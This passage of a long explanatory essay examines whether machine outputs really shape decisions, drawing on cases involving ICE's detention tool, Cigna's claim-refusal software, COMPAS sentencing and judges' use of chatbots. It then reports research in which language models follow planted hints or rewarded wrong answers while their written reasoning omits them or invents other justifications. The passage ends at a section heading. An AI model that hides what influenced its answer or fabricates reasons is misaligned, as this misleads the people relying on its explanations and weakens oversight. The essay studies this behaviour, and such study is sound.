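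The plaintiffs went back to court in March 2025. By their count, the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. On 7 August 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement, writing that the office "has not changed its policies or practices in any measurable way". Biden was president for most of the period he examined, so the practice had continued after the administration that changed the tool left office. Hellerstein ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for every day that ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

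The settlement establishes what the tool could recommend in March 2022, but it left ICE free to change the program afterwards. In mid-2025 the government adopted a new reading of immigration law that required it to detain, without bond, anyone who had entered without inspection. This reduced the number of decisions on which the tool could advise. The federal appeals court in New York rejected that reading in April 2026, according to NYCLU's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Against Trump Administration’s New Mandatory Detention Policy*.

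### Cigna's doctors and the PxDx system

The roles were reversed at the US health insurer Cigna, where software selected the claims to refuse and the company presented the refusals as its doctors' decisions. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described the system, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), in a March 2023 investigation for ProPublica. The software flags a claim if the procedure does not match a diagnosis for which Cigna will pay, and a company doctor then signs off on the refusal. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

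Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors did not open patients' records, and one former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

PxDx could produce different answers for different claims, so it was a real input to Cigna's decisions, but it is doubtful that the doctor's review was. A doctor who has not opened the file has no medical facts on which to disagree with the software, so the signature adds no information about whether the patient needed the treatment. The time spent per claim is strong evidence of this, but a more direct measure would be how often doctors paid a claim that PxDx had flagged. If they almost never did, Cigna could have removed their review with little change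 to the results.

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it helped Cigna pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. Cigna also said that nobody was denied care, because the review took place after treatment, and that doctors could appeal or resubmit a claim with the right codes. These points affect how much harm the system did, though a patient whose claim fails may still have to pay the bill. They do not show that a doctor considered the claim. If matching codes requires no medical judgment, Cigna could have told patients that software had refused their claims.

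Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their claims but allowed others to proceed, including the argument that Cigna had let software make decisions that its health plans reserved for a medical director. Drozd ruled only on whether the complaint was legally sufficient and did not decide how the doctors had reviewed the insurance claims.

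## Judges who cite a machine and say it changed nothing

Judges in Wisconsin, in Colombia and on the US federal appeals court in Atlanta cited or printed a machine's output in their rulings even though, by their own account or under the law at the time, it had not affected the result. Unlike Cigna's doctors, these judges examined the cases in front of them, which makes it harder to see why they included the output.

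### Eric Loomis's risk score

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement dismissed the other charges but allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

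The judge received a background report that included a COMPAS assessment, which rates a person from one to ten on three kinds of risk. Loomis's scores were high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge still told Loomis that he was a high risk to the community according to COMPAS. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized".

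Loomis asked to be resentenced, arguing among other things that he could not check the accuracy of a score when Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept its formula secret. At a hearing on this request, the judge said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same", and that the scores had only reinforced what the other factors showed. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided in July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this account, found that the judge had given the scores "little or no weight", and upheld the sentence.

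Loomis's lawyer had conceded that he would not be challenging the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. This suggests that the sentence was lawful without the scores, but not that the judge would have imposed it without them. The main evidence for the second claim is the judge's own statement, made after Loomis had challenged the sentence, when a different answer could have led to a new hearing. The statement may well be true, since Loomis had a long record, including 12 arrests, but nobody could check it.

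The statement also covers only the removal test. The judge described the outcome with no scores, but not with three low ones. A judge who would refuse probation without any score might hesitate after seeing a low one. The Wisconsin Supreme Court evidently thought that low scores could matter, because it listed diverting low-risk offenders from prison among the proper uses of COMPAS. If low scores could have helped Loomis, the assessment was a real input to his sentence, even if the sentence would have been the same without it.

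The justices allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges also could not treat a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender could be safely supervised in the community, and they had to identify other factors that independently supported the sentence. One justice added in a concurrence (a separate opinion agreeing with the result) that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it.

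That distinction makes sense if relying on a score means letting it replace the judge's own assessment. If it means letting the score affect the decision at all, judges may consider the score only when it has no effect, which makes considering it pointless. Simple Justice's *Shifting Sentencing Blame* (2017) noted a similar tension in the ruling, which treated the COMPAS report as valuable information but held that Loomis would have received the same sentence without it.

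### ChatGPT in the Cartagena ruling

The Colombian case concerned a young boy with autism whose mother lived in extreme poverty. She asked his health insurer to waive the fees for his therapy and to pay for his transport. The insurer would not waive the fees, so she brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights. A municipal court in Cartagena ruled in her favour in December 2022, and the insurer appealed.

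The appeal judge upheld that decision on 30 January 2023. His ruling set out his conclusion, the relevant parts of the constitution and a 2016 precedent about another autistic child whose mother had sought help with the same costs. He found that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care. He then said he would use AI to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted", and printed four questions he had put to ChatGPT and its answers.

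He asked whether an autistic minor was exempt from the fees, whether courts should grant a *tutela* in such cases, whether the fees were a barrier to care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. All four answers supported the family, although the second added that each case depended on its facts.

Colombia's Constitutional Court decided on its own initiative to review the judge's use of ChatGPT. *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) held that he had not violated the right to due process. The justices wrote that they did not question the ruling's validity, because the judge had made the decision before he used ChatGPT. They also stressed that he had weighed the evidence and applied the law himself.

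The court had two main pieces of evidence that the judge made his decision before consulting ChatGPT. He had testified to this under oath, and in his written ruling his questions to ChatGPT come after the legal analysis. The layout of the ruling is weak evidence, because a judge can consult a chatbot first and put its answers at the end. The circumstances of the case are more persuasive, because they gave him little need of ChatGPT to reach his conclusion. He had a closely matching precedent and a lower-court decision supporting the same result, and the insurer had not disproved the mother's claim that she could not pay.

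Yet the judge had also written that ChatGPT's answers should form part of the ruling's grounds. On the court's account, he therefore presented as a ground something that had played no part in the decision. This meets two of the three conditions for legitimation theater. The third, that the display made people more willing to accept the decision, is doubtful, since two of the Constitutional Court's justices and the national ombudsman's office had urged the court to take the case because of the AI issue.

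The judge's wish to set an example is a better explanation for including the answers than saving time. In his testimony, he said he had wanted to send society a message about transparency. He also described the AI passages as "doctrine without doctrinal writers", meaning legal commentary that no commentator had written. In the ruling, he said that AI could save time in drafting, once a judge had checked the information. But adding four answers to an argument that was already complete saves no time. The checking was not thorough either, since the first answer attributed the fee exemption to Law 1753 of 2015, a national development plan that does not regulate it.

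In March 2024, the court's staff put the judge's questions to ChatGPT 3.5, the same version the judge had used. When they repeated the first question word for word, ChatGPT no longer answered "yes" but said that exemptions could vary by country and suggested consulting local sources. When they introduced themselves as a Colombian labour judge, it discussed Colombian law but said that an exemption could depend on the disability and the family's finances. OpenAI may have changed the model since January 2023, so the test cannot show what ChatGPT would have answered if the judge had asked a second time that month.

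The Corte Constitucional found that the judge had not fully met its standards of transparency and responsibility. It criticized him for asking questions directed at resolving the case and for giving ChatGPT too little context. It also said that judges should not ask general-purpose tools like it how to decide a case. The court kept the fee waiver, which it based on Colombian disability and health law, and widened the order on transport.

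### Judge Newsom's chatbots

James Snell, a landscaper, installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's backyard and was later sued over an injury. His insurer refused to defend him. A district court ruled for the insurer because it did not think the accident arose from "landscaping", the work the policy covered. In *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit upheld that result on a different ground. In his insurance application, Snell had denied doing any work on recreational or playground equipment, and a quirk of Alabama law made that answer decisive, as *AI Tools Spark Debate Over Insurance Policy Interpretation* explains.

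Judge Kevin Newsom joined the court's opinion in full. In a concurrence, he described asking ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, about the meaning of "landscaping". According to Carrier Management (2024), their answers suggested that Snell's work counted as landscaping. That conclusion favoured the side that lost, but the court did not need to reject it, because the outcome did not depend on that question. The case therefore provides little evidence under the dissent test.

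In a passage that AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* quotes, Newsom proposed only that chatbots might supply "additional datapoints" alongside dictionaries and other interpretive tools. Some readers took the concurrence to mean more, including Losey (2024), who wrote in *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* that Newsom had admitted using ChatGPT to help decide the case. Displayed AI reasoning can evidently give this impression even when the judge has joined an opinion that rests on other grounds.

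Newsom returned to the subject in September 2024, in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Deleon*. Deleon had pointed a gun at a shop cashier, taken money and stamps, and left within about a minute. The federal sentencing guidelines prescribe a higher offence level if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Nothing indicated that Deleon had touched the cashier, but the court's earlier rulings applied the increase whenever a robber left the victim no choice but to comply. All three judges thought those rulings were wrong but followed them because only the full court or the Supreme Court could overturn them.

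No chatbot could have changed that outcome. Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" because, he wrote, "I couldn't help myself". It replied that the phrase meant limiting someone's movement by physical force or a device. This matched his own view, which made him wary, so he asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude and got a similar answer. When he asked Claude again, the wording changed but the meaning stayed much the same. This unsettled him, so he ran what Greenberg Traurig's *Sequel Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024) calls a "mini experiment", submitting the same query repeatedly. He came to see the variation as similar to how people use language in ordinary conversation.

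Newsom wanted the full court to rehear the issue and overrule its precedents, and the chatbots' definitions supported his argument. They had no effect on Deleon's sentence, but they could influence a later case if other judges found them persuasive.

### The dilemma

If a machine's output affects a ruling, the losing party may have a legal objection. Loomis could argue that a secret formula had helped send him to prison. The Corte Constitucional warned that a ruling based on false AI output could be invalid, and that letting AI replace the judge's reasoning would violate the right to be judged by a proper court. A judge can avoid these objections by saying that the output made no difference, but then has to explain why the ruling cites it.

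This pressures judges to describe the machine as both useful and irrelevant. Both courts upheld the decisions they were reviewing partly because the machine had not determined the outcome. A judge who says "the score persuaded me" therefore takes a greater legal risk than one who says "the score confirmed what I already thought", and may be tempted to give the second account even when the first is more accurate. A judge may also decide by hunch and look for precedents afterwards, but a precedent can support a ruling whether or not it influenced the judge, because it has legal authority that a COMPAS score or a chatbot's answer lacks.

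The most plausible reply is that the output corroborates the decision, and the judge in Loomis's case gave this explanation. Doctors seek second opinions even when they are fairly sure of a diagnosis, and agreement can rightly make them more confident without changing the treatment. Whether the explanation works depends on how likely the machine would have been to agree with a wrong decision.

### When agreement is evidence

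Suppose that a judge is right in 80 percent of cases of a certain kind. She consults a tool that agrees with 90 percent of her right rulings and 30 percent of her wrong ones. Of 1,000 rulings, 800 are right and the tool agrees with 720 of them. It also agrees with 60 of the 200 wrong ones. When the tool agrees, the chance that she is right is therefore 720 out of 780, or about 92 percent. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

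0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.92

Suppose instead that she asks leading questions, and the tool agrees with 95 percent of her correct rulings and 90 percent of her wrong ones. It agrees more often than before, but its agreement is much weaker evidence that she is right. It agrees with 760 correct rulings and 180 wrong ones, so when it agrees, her chance of being right rises from 80 percent to only about 81.

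A tool can also be a poor check because it uses the same information as the judge. An error in the file that misleads her may also make the tool's output wrong. In the table, such a tool agrees with 75 percent of her wrong rulings.

| Invented tool | Agrees when she is right | Agrees when she is wrong | Chance she is right if it agrees | Chance she is right if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
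| Asked neutral questions | 90% | 30% | 92% | 36% |
| Works from the same file | 90% | 75% | 83% | 62% |
| Asked leading questions | 95% | 90% | 81% | 67% |

The last column shows why it is hard to claim that a tool corroborated a decision but could not have changed it. If agreement from the first tool raises the judge's confidence to 92 percent, disagreement should lower it to 36 percent, and she ought to reconsider her decision. If she would have ignored disagreement, she was not treating the tool as evidence.

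The judge could reasonably ignore the first tool's disagreement if she were almost certain to begin with. If she were 99 percent likely to be right, she would still be about 93 percent likely to be right after the tool disagreed. But its agreement would raise that figure to only about 99.7 percent, a gain hardly worth citing in the ruling. A tool's agreement can therefore add much to a judge's confidence only if its disagreement could have cast serious doubt on the decision.

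Loomis's COMPAS scores look most like the second tool. The scores depend largely on criminal history, according to a Northpointe guide that the Wisconsin Supreme Court cites. The judge had already counted Loomis's history against him, so the scores were not an independent opinion, though they may have added something by comparing him with other offenders. The right sentence is also harder to define than the right diagnosis, because a sentence is meant to punish and deter as well as to reduce risk.

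ChatGPT's answers in Cartagena may be closer to the third. The judge's first question translates roughly as "Autistic minor is exempt from paying fees for his therapies?", and the reply began "Yes, that is correct", as if he had made a statement. He could have tested whether ChatGPT was simply agreeing with him by asking whether the family of an autistic child had to pay. The court's staff repeated his questions but did not reverse them, so the rates of agreement are unknown. The answer he printed was right about the exemption but wrong about the law behind it, so even a tool that usually reaches the right conclusion can give bad reasons.

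Newsom's question in *Deleon* was more neutral because it asked what a phrase meant without suggesting an answer. Similar replies from ChatGPT and Claude are some evidence of ordinary usage, although companies train such models on largely similar text. Asking one model repeatedly shows how consistent it is, but a model can be consistently wrong.

### Open experiments and borrowed authority

A judge may also include a machine's output to show how the machine performs. Newsom did this fairly openly in *Deleon*, where he printed his questions and the chatbots' replies, named the free versions he had used, and reported the variation that had worried him. A reader can repeat the exercise and disagree with him about what it shows. Deleon had no grounds to claim that the chatbots had lengthened his sentence.

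When the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as high risk, the judge borrowed the tool's authority and presented the judgment as a technical finding. Loomis could not examine that finding because the formula was secret. One Wisconsin Supreme Court justice complained that even the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The judge could instead have said "your record shows that you are likely to reoffend" and taken full responsibility for the conclusion.

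The Cartagena ruling falls somewhere between these. The judge disclosed his questions and the tool, and he seems to have sincerely wanted to show how courts might use it. But he offered the answers as grounds for a ruling about a child's medical care, and said he had checked them, although one contained a plain error. An experiment should allow for failure, but he gave no sign of what he would have done if ChatGPT had answered "no".

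### What courts ask judges to disclose

The Corte Constitucional requires Colombian judges who use AI to tell the parties, explain how the system works and why they needed it, and disclose what place its output has in the decision. The court also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines and circulate the ruling, and the council prepared a question-and-answer summary for courts across the country (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024).

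Guidance elsewhere leaves more to the judge. Under guidance that the judiciary of England and Wales reissued in October 2025, judges generally do not have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. California's court system adopted a standard in July 2025 under which judges should consider whether to disclose their use of generative AI to create content for the public. A judge following either could let a chatbot influence a decision without telling the parties. The Corte Constitucional saw this risk in Colombia, where judges' use of AI in rulings had come to light only when they declared it.

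A judge's disclosure that they used AI does not show whether it affected the result. The judges in Wisconsin and Cartagena both mentioned their tools, but the higher courts still had to rely heavily on the judges' later accounts of their own thinking. Colombia's requirement to state the output's place in the decision comes closer to showing its effect, but a judge can satisfy it with the same kind of assurance. In the Cartagena case, a dated draft of the decision, saved before the judge opened ChatGPT, would have been much better evidence than the order of the paragraphs.

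## Models that follow a hint and give other reasons

Researchers can test whether a language model discloses what influenced its answer by asking it the same question twice, once with a planted hint and once without. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers can check whether it appears in the model's written reasoning. Often the model leaves out the hint and gives other reasons for the answer.

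These experiments concern the first link, and the planted hint has the same role as the inspector's note in the café owner's file.

### How the experiment works

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that these shifted models' answers without appearing in the models' explanations. Later versions of the experiment usually have four steps:

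1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the hint.

If 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and the traces for 12 of those 30 mention the hint, the mention rate is 40 percent. The other 70 answers don't count because the hint had no effect on them.

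A switch to the hinted answer is strong evidence that the hint had an effect, but not proof. Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, and some will switch to the hinted option by chance. Young reduced this problem by setting the models to choose the most probable next word each time, which makes their answers more repeatable.

### Mention rates for particular models

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known version of this experiment in 2025. They tested two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with six types of hint. Some were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion or a metadata tag containing the answer. Others suggested misconduct. In one of these, the model read that it had "gained unauthorized access to the system", was given the answer, and was left to decide whether to use it.

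When they followed a hint, Claude mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average and R1 39 percent. For prompts that included the unauthorized access hint, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. The traces that omitted the hints were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the models weren't leaving the hints out to save space.

Chen and colleagues thought a model might disclose hints more often if it depended more on its reasoning, so they trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems. Claude mentioned the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this more than 99 percent of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint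 less than 2 percent of the time. Anthropic illustrates the result with a question about what increases the risk of cancer, where the hint marks "fish" as correct. The model writes a long argument that fish increases the risk and never mentions the hint.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. The questions came from two standard tests, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each trace relied on the hint to reach its answer or only mentioned it in passing. By this standard, the models disclosed the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 cases, or about 70 percent. The rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently disclose the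 hint more often.

Disclosure also varied by type of hint, from about 79 percent of cases when the hint came from unauthorized access to an answer key to only 35.5 percent when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Models may therefore be least likely to disclose influences that look ordinary. Young also describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A model working from an office's files might likewise fail to mention an accurate note more often than a misleading one.

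R1's rate in Young's experiment was 74.8 percent, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, DeepSeek may have updated the model, and Claude Sonnet 4 applied a broader definition of disclosure. The choice of measure also makes a large difference. When Young used a second method, which searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, R1's rate rose to 94.8 percent. For hints that cited a professor, the average across all models was 53.9 percent with the first method and 97.3 percent with the second. A trace can contain the word "professor" without making clear that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

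A single mention rate is therefore a poor guide to how open a model is. Comparisons within one experiment are more useful, but they can also depend on the measure. Seed-1.6-Flash ranked last under both of Young's methods, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh under the first and top under the second.

### Influences buried in a file

A planted hint usually appears beside the question, where a model can hardly miss it. In an office, the influence is more likely to be in a file that the model retrieves. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the location makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on contested subjects, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with evidence of what the user would like to hear. The evidence appeared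 either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. It was also either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

The researchers counted how many traces included a stated decision to tailor the answer, among answers that matched the user's preference. This is a stricter test than checking whether the trace mentions the preference at all. All 15 models, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, stated such a decision less often when the evidence came from a tool result instead of a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between user messages and tool results was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Across all cases, every model followed the preference without stating a decision to do so more often with tool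 results than with user messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that gap by at most 7 percentage points.

Some of the answers probably matched the user's preference by chance, since each preference had two opposing sides and the models followed it only about half the time. In those cases, a trace that records no decision to tailor the answer may be accurate. But Gema and colleagues used the same text in the user's message and the tool result, so chance matches are unlikely to explain why disclosure fell for every model when only its location changed.

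An inspector's recommendation in a file the model reads is similar to the tool results in this experiment. If the office's system behaves like these models, its published reasons are less likely to mention a recommendation found in a file than one an officer typed into the question.

### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Hint experiments are artificial, as the researchers who ran them acknowledge. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar behaviour on ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as "Did film A come out later than film B?" and "Did film B come out later than film A?", so that the correct answer was "yes" to one and "no" to the other. They asked each question ten times and looked for models that consistently gave the same answer to both.

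Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave contradictory answers about the Ajay River, in India, and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, the model reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it reasoned that "south" had no practical meaning because the two places were on different continents, and again answered "no". It answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

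Someone who saw only the second answer might find the argument odd but sincere. The first answer shows that the model could compare latitudes and used the comparison when it led to "no". In other pairs, models changed the facts, for example by giving the same film two different release dates, each of which supported the same answer.

The researchers counted a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least half and the model also leaned towards the wrong answer on similar questions. By this standard, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 13.49 percent of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42 percent, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short allowance for reasoning, on two pairs, or 0.04 percent. These rates can't be compared with the mention rates because they are shares of all the questions asked, not only of the cases where something had demonstrably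 influenced the answer. A model can therefore have a very low contradiction rate and still fail to mention most of the hints it follows, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly less consistent when allowed much more reasoning. On some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information, it now wrote a longer trace and made up reasons for "yes" or "no".

Arcuschin and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that a model leans towards "yes" or "no" on questions of a certain form and then builds an argument to fit. Measurements of the models' internal activity gave this some support. The researchers also suggest that reordering a question may change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts then lead it to an answer. In that case, the reasoning would have caused the answer, but the wording of the question would have influenced the reasoning.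 Under either explanation, the trace does not show that the wording mattered.

### The trace, the summary and the answer

The experiments so far mostly examined the trace, the most detailed text a reasoning model writes. The public usually doesn't see the trace. A company may show a summary instead, followed by the model's final answer, which may include its own justification. The summary and the answer can each leave out something that appeared in an earlier text.

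Young measured part of this loss by searching both the trace and the final answer for words related to the hint. The table gives the results for eight of the 12 models.

| Model | Hint words in the trace | Hint words in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
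| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful traces of all the models by the stricter measure, but its answers almost never mentioned the hint. Someone who read only the answers would learn less about what influenced them from this model than from DeepSeek-R1, an older model whose traces scored lower.

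*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a second paper on the same experiment, classified each of 10,506 hint-following cases by where the hint words appeared. They appeared only in the trace in 55.4 percent of cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4 percent, in neither in 11.8 percent, and only in the answer in 0.5 percent. Reading the trace would have exposed most of the influences that the answers left out, but about one case in eight would have remained hidden even from someone who read both.

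Young's keyword search is a rough measure. It misses paraphrases and probably counts some traces that use words such as "source" or "pattern" for unrelated reasons, especially since traces are much longer than answers. The prompts also asked the models to select exactly one option and did not ask them to explain their choice. A short answer that omits the hint may give no reasons at all, which is less misleading than a full justification that leaves out the hint.

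Full justifications are therefore closer to the letters that institutions publish. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then classified the main type of argument in the reasoning before each verdict and, separately, in the justification after it. A model might reason, for example, that honesty is a value worth protecting and then justify its verdict by predicting the harm a lie would do.

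The reasoning and the justification used different types of argument on at least one dilemma in five for every model whose reasoning the researchers could read, with rates of 20.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42 percent for Llama 3.3. A single model made all the classifications, so some of these differences may come from inconsistent labelling. But random errors would not produce the shift toward arguments from consequences, which rose from about 8 percent of the reasoning texts to about 16 percent of the justifications. These arguments may be more common in justifications because they are easier to present briefly.

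Henselmans and colleagues then asked each model critical questions about its argument, such as whether another action would achieve the same goal, and two models scored the replies. The models defended their earlier reasoning only slightly better than their justifications, with average differences between 0.002 and 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison also favoured the reasoning, because a model defending it could see both texts, while a model defending the justification could see only the justification. The evidence that the arguments often change is therefore stronger than the evidence that they get worse.

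### What the companies let users see

Many companies that make leading models no longer release the reasoning traces that such comparisons depend on. Anthropic gives developers only summaries, which a different model writes. On Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and most of its other recent models, the summary is off by default, so developers receive an empty field unless they turn it on. On several of these models, asking for the internal reasoning in the answer instead may lead to a refusal.

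OpenAI similarly does not expose raw reasoning but gives developers a summary if they opt in, according to *Reasoning models*, its guide from when GPT-5.5 was current. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries of the model's "raw thoughts". Google attaches an encrypted record to each reasoning step, but the readable summary may be empty.

Open-weight models make more of their reasoning available. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as showing raw reasoning to developers and in their own chat interfaces. Developers who use OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can also see the raw reasoning, but OpenAI tells them in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* not to show it to end users, who can see a summary instead.

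This limits what outsiders can learn about the most capable models. They can plant a hint in a question to Claude Fable 5.2 and see whether the answer changes, but if the summary doesn't mention the hint, they can't tell whether the trace omitted it too. Henselmans and colleagues could not score GPT-5.4's reasoning because OpenAI returned it encrypted, and for Claude and Gemini they had only summaries, which other researchers have found can misrepresent the reasoning.

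An institution that publishes "the AI's reasoning" should therefore specify whether the text is the model's trace or a summary of it. If the café owner's letter contains a summary, a high mention rate in the underlying model's traces is weak evidence that the letter would disclose the inspector's note.

### Whether omission makes the reasoning false

These experiments show that the hint influenced the model and that the written reasoning did not mention it, but the reasoning may still have affected the answer. The hint could have acted through the reasoning, by making each step slightly more favourable to the hinted answer. The reasoning would then have helped to produce the answer, even though its account of the causes was incomplete.

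Small nudges can add up to a large effect. Suppose a model writes 21 independent steps, each supporting either "refuse" or "grant", and gives the answer that most steps support. Without the inspector's note, each step has a 40 percent chance of supporting "refuse", and the model refuses about 17 percent of the time. If the note raises that chance to 50 percent, the model refuses half the time. No single step has to look unusual, because the model could have written the same sentence about the narrow exit without the note.

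A model may also leave out the hint because it never learned to mention it, rather than to conceal it. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, so the models learn to write text that helps them find those answers, such as a calculation or a relevant fact. Recording where an idea came from may not help.

Some of the evidence fits this account. Zaman and Srivastava found that many traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, and Hao and colleagues changed models' answers by planting reasons in the trace. In the alternative explanation for the Ajay River answers, the wording of the question would also influence which facts the model recalled, and those facts would influence the answer.

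Other evidence suggests that models invent their reasons. In the experiment that rewarded wrong answers, Chen and colleagues found traces in which the model argued for the correct option, then abruptly switched to the hinted one without justification. Nudges that built up gradually would not produce such a sudden switch. They also noted that the models could answer the questions without much use of the written reasoning, so nudged steps in it would have less effect on the answer. When a model gives one film two release dates, at least one is false, whether the model chose it to fit the answer or recalled it wrongly.

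Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by taking the opening sentences a model wrote after seeing a hint, placing them after the same question without the hint, and letting the model continue. If the hint worked through the reasoning, the model should reach the hinted answer more often as more sentences are included. If the hint acted directly on the answer, the model should mostly return to the answer it gives without the hint, at least until the transplanted text includes the switch to the hinted answer.

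Even under the innocent explanation, the published reasons would be inadequate for the café owner. In the example with 21 steps, the four paragraphs did affect the answer, because different steps would have changed it. But the note raised the chance of refusal from 17 to 50 percent, so about two-thirds of the refusals would not have happened without it. If the owner widened the exit and applied again, the file given to the model would still contain "recommend refusal".

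## Answers settled before the reasoning is written

A model's reasoning may have helped to produce the answer even when it leaves out an important influence. But the reasoning can't have helped if the answer was already settled before the model wrote it, for instance if the licensing office's model had in effect chosen "refuse" by the time it finished reading the café owner's file. This is called pre-commitment, and researchers look for it by examining a model's internal activity.

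### How a probe works

As a language model reads and writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something about the model from these numbers. Cox and colleagues built probes to predict whether a model would answer "yes" or "no". They had each model answer 500 questions with step-by-step reasoning, and recorded its activations just before the reasoning began, at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They then subtracted one average from another:

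direction = average activations before a "yes" − average activations before a "no"

The difference-of-means formula subtracts the model's average activations before a "no" from its average activations before a "yes". Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the average is (3, 1) before a "yes" and (1, 2) before a "no", the difference is (2, −1). The probe scores a new question by how closely its activations point in that direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average "yes" scores 0.71 and the average "no" scores 0. A new question with activations of (2.5, 1.2) scores 0.61, so the model will probably answer "yes".

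Cox and colleagues tested the probes on 500 other questions and reported the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the probe gave a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model went on to answer "yes" than to a randomly chosen one that it answered "no". Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

A high AUC does not prove that the reasoning was unnecessary. A teacher may be able to predict which pupils will get a long division right, but those pupils still have to write out the working. The researchers therefore also removed the reasoning, replaced it and interfered with the activations.

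### Five small models and four kinds of question

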